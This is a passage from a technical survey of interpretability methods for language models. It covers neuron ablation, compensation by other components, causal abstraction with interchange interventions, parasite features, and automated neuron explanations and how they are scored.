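The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of $\hat y$ changes with the activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the log-probability would drop if the neuron were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the score is 0.6. The estimate can be off because the derivative can change as the activation falls to zero, but it takes little compute. Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt.

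The study then built a graph connecting two neurons if they appeared on these lists together much more often than chance would predict. If two neurons are each on the list for 1 percent of 10 million prompts, they would appear together by chance on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. Appearing together on 1,500 would be almost 16 standard deviations above chance. The study required at least 8 standard deviations and at least five joint appearances.

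The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities, or groups of strongly connected neurons. Its resolution setting controls how large the communities are, so Shilov and colleagues ran it at six settings and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were on the list for more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

The last step was to test the communities on new prompts. Each test sets some neurons to zero in the layers the community spans, or in a subset of those layers, and measures the KL divergence from the normal prediction:

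- Community necessity: removing the community must give a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must give at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing the community and the other neurons together, again except the always-on ones, must give at least 0.7.

The layer test is needed because some layers contribute little to some predictions. In such a layer, removing nearly everything would not hurt the prediction, so any group would seem sufficient. Even a community that passes all three tests is sufficient only in a limited sense, because attention and the other layers keep running.

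Two of the communities concern grammatical number. One has nine neurons in nine layers and helps choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Removing it after "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" changed the top prediction from "are" to "is". The other, in the first seven layers, detects the plural ending "-s". Without it, the model continued "some NGOs" with "leaders", as if "NGOs" were singular. However, the method could find only part of the mechanism for number agreement in "The keys to the cabinet", because it scores and changes neurons only at the last token and would miss any that act at "keys".

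### Six neurons after "an"

The article "an" requires the next word to begin with a vowel sound, and one community of neurons helps the model follow this rule. Shilov and colleagues tested six of these neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". They sampled the prompts without checking whether the community mattered there.

| MLP neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
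|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons nearly preserved the normal predictions. The main exceptions to the damage were set phrases such as "to give you an example", where other information supports the model's prediction.

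Surprisingly, removing six neurons did more harm than removing nearly all the neurons. Perhaps some of the others normally counteract the six, and do damage when the six are gone.

To see how each of the six contributes, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then tried all 64 combinations of the six.

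| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four (without 11888 and 3846) | 0.65 |
| Three (also without 14182) | 2.20 |
| 11888 and 3846 only | 0.07 |
| 11888 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888, in layer 14, restores most of the effect by itself, but removing it changes almost nothing when the other five are present. Removing the neurons one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of the six mattered. Shilov and colleagues compare the arrangement to redundant voting, in which votes have unequal weight and several combinations are enough to decide the outcome.

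The model may use a unit even if removing that unit alone has little effect. The investigator therefore also has to remove units in combination, or start with the whole group removed and add units back. How much this matters varies from group to group. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one of seven neurons raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### When other parts compensate

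In the "an" case, the remaining neurons were already sufficient. Other parts of a model can also change what they do after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a model with 7 billion weights and measured the logit of the token that had originally been most probable. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the drop in that logit. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less.

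*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) help produce "Mary". The model's preference for the right name was originally 2.57, and removing the three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

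One way to find backup heads is to measure the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

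Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for "backup" than a part that waits until another fails. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the logit of "are", and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds, so together they contribute 2. If we remove the first neuron, the second has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 2 although the first neuron was adding 4. The model appears to have repaired half the damage even though the second neuron is following the same rule as before.

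Varying the dose can separate the two explanations. A backup, which stays off until another part fails, should change suddenly at some dose, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of the 81 later units that the intervention could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence for counterweights in these tasks, but real backups may exist elsewhere. Under either explanation, the effect of an ablation understates the unit's contribution.

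Later layers may also rebuild a property that a researcher has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The method had removed only what a linear probe could use, so the later layers may have recovered the property from what was left.

### States the model never meets

Swapping in a value from another sentence is safer than using zero, but it can still produce an unnatural state. In the worked example, $(h_1, h_2)$ is (0, 2) for "the keys" and (−2, 0) for "the key". Suppose an investigator thinks that $h_1$ stores number and copies only that value from "the key" to "the keys". The result is (−2, 2), which no subject produces. Half the sum is 0, so the layer no longer indicates singular or plural. Half the difference is −2, twice its value for an inanimate subject.

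Suppose the next layer has a neuron that is active only when half the difference is below −1.5, and that it promotes "is". Ordinary text never activates this neuron, but the swap does, so the model prefers "is" and the investigator takes this as proof that $h_1$ alone stores number. Grant, Han and colleagues warn about such hidden pathways in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They also prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states for almost any shape the natural states might form. For instance, if the natural states fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle.

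Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders. A shift is harmless if it moves the state in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers, because the output stays the same.

An investigator can compare the activations an intervention produces with natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures how far an intervention changes the direction and length of the activation vector, and compares this with the differences between ordinary texts at the same position. This would catch a large, crude change but could easily miss a small, unnatural one in a single direction out of thousands, so the investigator should also check the particular direction being changed.

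### Important units with a different meaning

If removing a unit greatly hurts performance, the model needs that unit, but the unit may not mean what the investigator thinks. For example, removing the LSTM's syntax units together significantly reduced agreement accuracy for subjects like "the boy near the cars", so anyone looking only at accuracy might have concluded that these units store the subject's number. But unit 1150, the clearest of them, tracks the stretch between subject and verb, and other units store the number.

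Replacing the unit's value with its value from a sentence with a singular subject gives better evidence about what the unit means than removing the unit. For a unit like 1150, the swap should have little effect on the verb, because the unit's activity follows the sentence's structure and should be about the same for "boy" and "boys".

The six neurons for "an" have passed strict tests of importance, and the change from "essential" to "crucial" fits the idea that they promote words beginning with a vowel. But they might instead respond to the word "an" and leave the choice of vowel words to later layers. Ablation can't easily separate these explanations, because "an" and a following vowel sound almost always occur together. A more informative test would be to copy the neurons' activations into prompts that end in "a" and see whether words beginning with a vowel become more probable. Even then,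 the investigator would have to check that the later layers weren't treating the article as "an".

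## Matching units to the variables of a linguistic explanation

A linguist could write the agreement rule as a short procedure: find the subject, store its number, and choose the verb form that matches the stored number. The claim that a language model carries out this procedure is stronger than the claim that some unit affects the verb. The stronger claim requires one unit to represent the stored number. Earlier parts of the model have to set that unit according to the subject, and the model has to choose the verb form that matches the unit's value, even when an investigator has replaced that value.

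### The gap between a grammar and a list of numbers

*Generative Grammar, Neural Networks, and the Implementational Mapping Problem* (Dunbar, 2019) responds to the linguist Joe Pater's proposal to use neural networks to model how people learn grammars. Dunbar objected that after training we see only a sequence of numbers, so we can't tell whether the network has learned the kind of representation a linguist has in mind, such as a syntactic tree. Dunbar named this the implementational mapping problem.

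The name refers to the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr thought one has to analyze a complex system. The first defines the problem by stating which inputs go with which outputs. The second gives a method for getting from the inputs to the outputs and a way of encoding the information. The third, the implementational level, explains in what sense the physical system carries out that method. Generative linguists normally work on the first two levels and leave the third open.

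A model that gives "are" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet" has passed a test only at the first level. Knowing that networks can in principle approximate any function doesn't settle which grammar a particular network has learned. As Dunbar points out, it follows that networks can implement any grammar we can imagine, so this one could have learned the linguist's grammar in another notation, an approximation to it, a different grammar that the same theory allows, or something the theory rules out. For agreement, an approximation might be a rule that fails after long phrases. A rule that makes the verb agree with the majority of the nouns would fall outside most theories, because grammatical rules refer to structure.

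### One cause behind many sentences

Philosophers had already faced a similar problem with people, who follow grammatical rules that they can't state. In 1970, W. V. Quine asked how we could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit the speaker's behaviour. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered that rules that fit the same behaviour can imply different internal causes of it. By Davies's criterion, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal cause underlies all the cases that the rule covers.

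Suppose ten nouns, each in the singular and the plural, are combined with ten phrases such as "to the cabinet". That makes 200 sentence beginnings, of which 100 need "are". One network might memorize the verb for each beginning separately. Another might use a single stored value to choose the verb for all 100 plural beginnings. The two networks behave identically, but changing one memorized entry alters one verb, while changing the stored value alters 100. The common cause also has to be specific, because every prediction passes through the last layer, and damage there would change all 100 verbs along with every other prediction.

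Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this criterion to language models. Davies himself doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet it. He required all the inputs covered by a rule to share a property that sends them down the same causal path. In these networks, however, the pattern for a word changes with its context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical as long as similar inputs lie close together in activation space, and that a transformer's word embeddings meet this condition.

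Closeness doesn't guarantee that two inputs take the same path, so the evidence has to come mostly from interventions. Budding's main example is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of one MLP in GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's responses to paraphrases of the edited sentence mostly changed too, while its responses about unrelated facts mostly did not. A common cause would produce roughly this pattern. But Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other places worked about as well, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the cause was. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and suggests that a common cause may extend over several layers.

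The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied used separate units for singular and plural subjects, and others for short sentences, so no single cause covers all the cases of "the verb agrees with the subject". Narrower rules meet the criterion better, such as "a plural subject takes a plural verb even when a singular noun intervenes".

### Moving a value from one run to another

Causal abstraction makes the idea of a match precise. Geiger and colleagues treat both the procedure and the network as causal models, which are lists of variables with a function that computes each one from others. To intervene on a variable is to override its function and fix its value. The high-level model for agreement has the subject as its input, one inner variable $N$ for the stored number, and the verb as its output:

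$$N = \text{number of the subject} \qquad V = \begin{cases}\text{are} & \text{if } N \text{ is plural}\\ \text{is} & \text{if } N \text{ is singular}\end{cases}$$

An alignment then links the two models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the network's variables into blocks, one for each high-level variable and one for everything left over, with a rule for translating each block's values. If the blocks must consist of whole neurons, alignment fails in the earlier worked example, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ each mix number with animacy. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the investigator to re-describe the layer in new coordinates first. Here the new coordinates are $(h_1+h_2)/2$, which the alignment matches to $N$ (+1 for plural, −1 for singular), and $(h_1-h_2)/2$, which holds animacy and goes into the leftover block.

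The procedure is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, the investigator makes the change $i$ in the network $\mathcal{L}$, runs it and translates the result with $\tau$. On the right, the investigator translates $i$ with $\omega$, makes the translated change in the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ and runs that model.

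The usual change is the swap described earlier, which takes a value from one sentence (the source) and puts it into another (the base). Making this swap in both models is called an interchange intervention.

| | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Number | Animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The key to the cabinet" | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Source: "The keys to the cabinet" | (0, 2) | +1 | −1 |
| Base with the source's number | (0, 2) | +1 | −1 |

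In the high-level model, moving $N$ from the source to the base changes the verb from "is" to "are". The network passes if its verb also changes to "are".

We can't tell from this pair whether only number has moved, because the result is exactly the state for "the keys". "The dogs near the cabinet" is a better source. Its state is (2, 0), with number +1 and animacy +1. Moving only its number into "The key to the cabinet" again gives (0, 2), the state for a plural object, whereas copying the whole state would also copy its animacy.

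If every such swap has the predicted effect, the unit can also meet Harding's criteria for representing number, because it carries the information, uses it to affect the verb and can hold a wrong value. In a transformer, a swap at "cabinet" in an early layer may do nothing because attention brings the number over from "key" only in a later layer, so one failure doesn't refute the procedure.

### Scoring ten swaps

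Real networks rarely pass on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap. Here are ten invented pairs. The third column gives the verb that the procedure requires, and the fourth gives the verb required by a rival procedure that stores the number of the last noun.

| Base | Source | Subject rule | Last-noun rule | Network |
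|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | The key to the cabinets | is | are | are |
| The dog near the car | The dogs near the cars | are | are | are |
| The dogs near the cars | The dog near the car | is | is | is |
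| The dog near the cars | The dogs near the car | are | is | are |
| The dogs near the car | The dog near the cars | is | are | are |
| The key to the cabinet | The dog near the cars | is | are | is |
| The dogs near the car | The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |

The network's output matches the subject rule in eight of the ten pairs (80 percent) and the last-noun rule in six. If the aligned unit had no effect, a network that was otherwise always right would still score 20 percent on the subject rule, because the last two pairs require no change.

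The rules disagree on six pairs, and the network follows the subject in four of them. Six pairs are far too few to decide between the rules, so a real test needs hundreds. In both errors, the base has a plural subject, and the source has a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Perhaps the last noun's number partly affects the unit, and the rest of the plural base then determines the verb.

In this procedure the verb depends only on $N$, so copying the source's entire state, at every position, would reproduce the source's verb and score 100 percent without isolating $N$. The high-level model also needs a variable whose value the base must keep, such as tense. With "Today the key to the cabinet" as the base and "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" as the source, moving only the number should give "are", but copying everything gives "were".

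### Learning the direction

In a layer with thousands of coordinates, nobody knows in advance which direction to swap. Geiger and others proposed distributed alignment search to find it, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out how it works:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions the variable will occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's coordinates.
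3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both states, and overwrite the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source. Then rotate back and let the later layers finish.
4. Compute the loss, $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is the output that the high-level model gives after the same swap.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the loss, leave the network's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.
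6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that weren't used in training.

For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the swap in step 3 is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(w\cdot h_{\text{source}} - w\cdot h_{\text{base}}\right)w$$

In the worked example, the search should converge to $w = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. With "the dogs" as the source and "the key" as the base, the bracket is $2\sqrt2$, so the formula adds (2, 2) to (−2, 0) and gives (0, 2), as before.

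Unlike a probe, this search learns to produce the right verb, so it can't select a direction that has no effect on the output, such as the unused unit $h_3$ alone. But it can select any direction that produces the right verb, whether or not the model uses that direction to choose the verb in ordinary text.

### Directions that work for the wrong reason

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can succeed through a dormant pathway. This illusion requires one direction that varies with the property but has no effect on the output, and another that stays at zero on ordinary text but would affect the output if activated. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument and the reply to it.

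Suppose the value along the first direction is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and a positive value along the second promotes "are". The base state, with a singular subject, is then (−1, 0), and the source state, with a plural subject, is (1, 0). Swapping along the first direction changes nothing that later layers use, and swapping along the second has no effect because both states are 0 there. But swapping along the diagonal between them gives (0, 1). This activates the second direction and changes the verb to "are", so the investigator seems to have found where the model stores grammatical number.

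Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses a network's null space, meaning the directions that later layers ignore. Geiger is an author of both papers. The illusion doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the verb, but it misleads someone who wants to find where the model stores number, because the dormant direction is always zero on ordinary text.

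Sutter and colleagues describe a related failure in which neither direction is dormant. They imagine copying an ordinary English model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Yet a direction that combines this neuron with the model's real number direction can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

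For example, let the new neuron be −2 for men and +2 for women, and let number again be −1 for singular. "The man next to the counter" has the state (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). Replacing the first state's component along the diagonal with the second's gives (0, 1), which is plural, so the verb becomes "are". They call the result a parasite feature, because it uses a difference between inputs along one direction to change the model's state along another. They argue that trained models already contain many directions that separate inputs without affecting the output in question, so no such neuron needs to be added. In experiments on agreement and on two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found parasite features with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

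Two checks would catch the invented case. The first is to include test pairs that require no change, such as a sentence used as its own source. Under the false rule, "the woman" takes "are", but this swap leaves the model's output at "is", so the rule fails on that pair whatever the alignment. The second is to split the learned direction into its parts and swap along each separately. Swapping the gender neuron alone has no effect, and swapping along the number direction alone changes nothing because its value is the same in both sentences. The dormant pathway fails in the same way, while a direction that really stores number should keep working after the investigator removes the part that doesn't affect later layers. The split is rarely this clean in a trained network, since a direction may affect later layers only weakly.

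### Any network, any procedure

A rotation can only turn the coordinates of a layer. If information may also lie along curves, the investigator may want to allow nonlinear alignments. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the alignment, any procedure for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
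- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the procedure's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Pimentel and colleagues needed the second assumption to show that activations contain as much information as the sentence. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues think it holds well enough in practice. The result covers the interventions investigators normally use, whose values come from actual inputs.

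The proof uses the alignment as a look-up table. Every sentence has its own state, so an unrestricted map can give each state an arbitrary code, with one part for the variable and another for everything else. A swap combines parts of two codes, and the map can translate that combination back into a state that makes the network produce the required verb. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The proof holds regardless of how the network normally chooses verbs.

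Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to continue a text like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The procedure stores only whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align the procedure with them. Nonlinear maps could also align it with models of every size that still had random weights, with accuracy reaching 100 percent. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of training onward, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own.

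On a simpler task, judging whether two pairs of objects are alike, the choice of alignment map also affected where the intermediate judgements appeared to be located. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small network when the maps were linear, which suggests that these judgements are no longer easy to manipulate there, but the drop disappeared when the maps were nonlinear.

### Which alignments to allow

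These results raise the earlier worry that a probe may learn a property itself rather than find it in the model, but here the alignment can learn the whole task. The most common remedy is to restrict the alignment to linear maps, because the next layer can read a linearly stored value in one step. Linear probes are used for the same reason.

Considering only linear maps could miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern rather than its direction. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. For grammatical number, a linear map seems a sensible starting point, since linear probes and linear interventions have both worked well.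 But a linear map doesn't guarantee a real match, as the parasite features show, and linear maps sometimes scored higher on the name task than the model itself.

In the latest version of their paper, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations trivially. They think an alignment that gives perfect control shows that the network implements the procedure in a minimal sense, but not that the procedure explains much.

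In one of their examples, a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects judges the first pair, then computes the final answer from all four objects without judging the second pair separately. One can still recover a "judgement of the second pair" by comparing the circuit's two results, and so translate the circuit into the obvious three-step procedure. But under this translation, changing only the judgement of the first pair means replacing the function that computes the final answer, which is an odd thing to count as changing one value.

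They argue that good explanations, unlike such cases, predict what happens on new inputs. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations should also be able to solve it with arrows. They cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency. The look-up table behind the theorem has no entries for new sentences, and Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear alignments for the name task failed on names that hadn't occurred in training. An alignment for agreement should stay accurate on new nouns, and on "The keys that the guard lost" after training on "The keys to the cabinet".

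Testing for generalization would not rule out the direction that mixes gender with number, because the gender neuron responds to "the waitress" and "the king" as well as to "the woman" and "the man", so controls are also necessary. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks from probes to these searches. For agreement, the investigator could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and again on the trained model for a rule known to be false, such as one that makes the verb depend on the subject's gender. If either control comes close to the accuracy for the real rule, the alignment is probably performing computation that the model doesn't.

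## Describing a unit in words and scoring the description

A label such as "active after plural subjects" is a hypothesis that new sentences can disprove. It predicts that the unit will be more active at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" than in "The key to the cabinet". A full description must also cover how the unit's activity affects the output.

The texts that activate a unit don't determine its effect on the model's output, and its effect doesn't determine which texts activate it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of a 2023 project, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. This neuron might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help to count sentences. The list of texts that activate it would look the same in both cases. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" shows the opposite problem, because its inputs alone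 would look like a jumble.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

Nobody can label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in the full paper of the same name, used GPT-4 to label them all and to score the labels. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, summarize the procedure:

1. Explain: run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and find the five with the neuron's highest activations. Give these to GPT-4, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description.
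2. Simulate: give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts without activations, and ask it to predict the activation at every token.
3. Correlate: compare the predicted activations $s_i$ with the real ones $a_i$.

The score is the correlation coefficient

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with two rival labels.

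| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Prediction from "plural nouns" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "a plural subject and the words between it and its verb" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The real activations average 5, so they differ from their average by −5, 3, 1, 1 and 0. The predictions from "plural nouns" average 2 and differ from it by −2, 8, −2, −2 and −2. The products of these pairs add up to 30, so the score is $30/\sqrt{80\times 36}$, or 0.56. The longer label scores 0.93. "Plural nouns" gets a respectable score even though it predicts no activity on three tokens where the unit is clearly active. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a simulator that predicted 5 instead of 10 throughout would get the same scores.

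### What the 1.7 percent measured

About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7 percent, scored above 0.7. The score is a correlation, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in activation that the predictions account for. For these neurons, a short label written by GPT-4 therefore let GPT-4 predict about half of the variation or more. This result depends on the excerpts used for scoring, some of which were among those that activated the neuron most, while the rest were random.

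A low score could result from the neuron itself, the explainer, the simulator, the excerpts or the limit on the label's length. Lee and colleagues showed that the explainer's prompt can also affect the score by changing only how the excerpts were presented. The original prompt listed every token with its activation. Their simplest alternative gave the plain text, followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and in a blind comparison the average human rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the prompts made no significant difference, so GPT-3.5's low scores were partly due to its difficulty with the original format.

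OpenAI reports that GPT-4's labels scored higher when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised the labels after seeing the unit's activations on them. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

Some of the low scores may also reflect the choice of neurons as units. In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe how Bills and colleagues searched for directions that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search selected them for their scores, but it shows that GPT-4's descriptions could score much higher in the same layer. Cammarata's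 later estimate of 70 percent for the same model used a different standard.

Correlation also treats all errors alike, whether or not they matter to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore tried a second score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n{=}s)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

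$m(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on text $x$. The other two predictions come from setting neuron $n$ to its simulated activations $s$ or to its average $\mu$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means that they preserve it no better than the average does. Scoring every neuron this way would have taken too much compute, so most of the published scores are correlations. Even this second score tests only how well the label predicts activations, and doesn't describe what the neuron does to the output.

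### Testing the labels that scored best

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6 percent of neurons reached. They used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and to put each one in a sentence. A phrase counted as a false positive if the neuron was inactive on it. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether each one fit the label.

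On average, 64 percent of the phrases that fit a label activated the neuron, and 50 percent of the strings that activated the neuron fit the label. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", for example, was active on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. Huang and colleagues call the two percentages precision and recall, the reverse of the names used earlier for a unit, because they treat the label as the predictor. The two combine into an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels did contain information.

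The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero. A label that is right about strong activations but wrong about weak ones would do badly on it and could still do well on the correlation score. Across the 300 labels, the correlation between the two scores was only −0.1. However, all the labels had correlation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can make two scores look unrelated even if they are related over a wider one.

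Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strongest five all contain "2000", so only the random five could reveal the error. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5 percent. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about 2001. A label that confuses the subject with the last noun could also score too high, because mismatched sentences are a minority.

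They also tested whether the neurons have the causal role that the labels suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from a run with a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had this role. This could be because the labels are wrong or because several neurons share the role, as the six neurons for "an" do. Either way, the result counts against using these labels to choose which neuron to edit.

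Labels written in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, so the label needs clarifying before anyone can test it. Researchers could instead write labels in a programming language, which would work for four-digit years but would be hard for "sarcastic remarks".

### Cheaper scores and trained describers

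Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses tests that need less to score labels of dictionary features. In detection scoring, a judge model is given a label and a set of texts, and predicts for each text whether the unit is active anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct predictions. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

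Detection works best for rare properties. It would be nearly useless for testing the description "active after plural subjects" on 64-token excerpts, since most contain a plural subject and the judge would almost always answer yes. The investigator would have to use short texts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets" and ask only about the last word.

A judge can also write the test texts. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and others in which a model writes texts that fit the label. The score is how many standard deviations higher the unit's average activation is on these texts than on unrelated ones. This tests for false positives directly, which random excerpts rarely do. On artificial units with known labels, the full method of labelling and scoring found the correct label 88 percent of the time. That fell to about 67 percent with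 a restricted set of texts or a lot of added noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect even the lower figure is too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the correct labels.

In 2024, Dami Choi and others at Transluce, an interpretability lab, fine-tuned an explainer and a simulator for this task. They generated several candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that the resulting labels did better than human ones on automated measures.

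Choosing the best of many candidates exaggerates its score. If 20 labels are equally good and chance shifts each score by about 0.05, the winner's score will be about 0.09 too high on average. The winner therefore needs a new score on excerpts that weren't used to choose it. Outscoring people on an automated measure is also weaker evidence that a describer writes better labels if its training and selection used a similar measure and the people's labels didn't have that advantage.

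### Short labels and long ones

A short label is easy to test but may miss much of what a unit responds to. For example, the invented unit from the section on activating texts was active on 10,000 tokens, 6,000 of them plural nouns. Suppose 2,500 of the others are plural pronouns and words such as "several", and the remaining 1,500 have no visible pattern.

| Label | Active tokens covered in the original texts | Active tokens covered in new texts |
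|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 60% | 60% |
| "Plural nouns, plural pronouns and words such as 'several'" | 85% | 85% |
| The same, plus a list of the other 1,500 tokens in their contexts | 100% | 85% |

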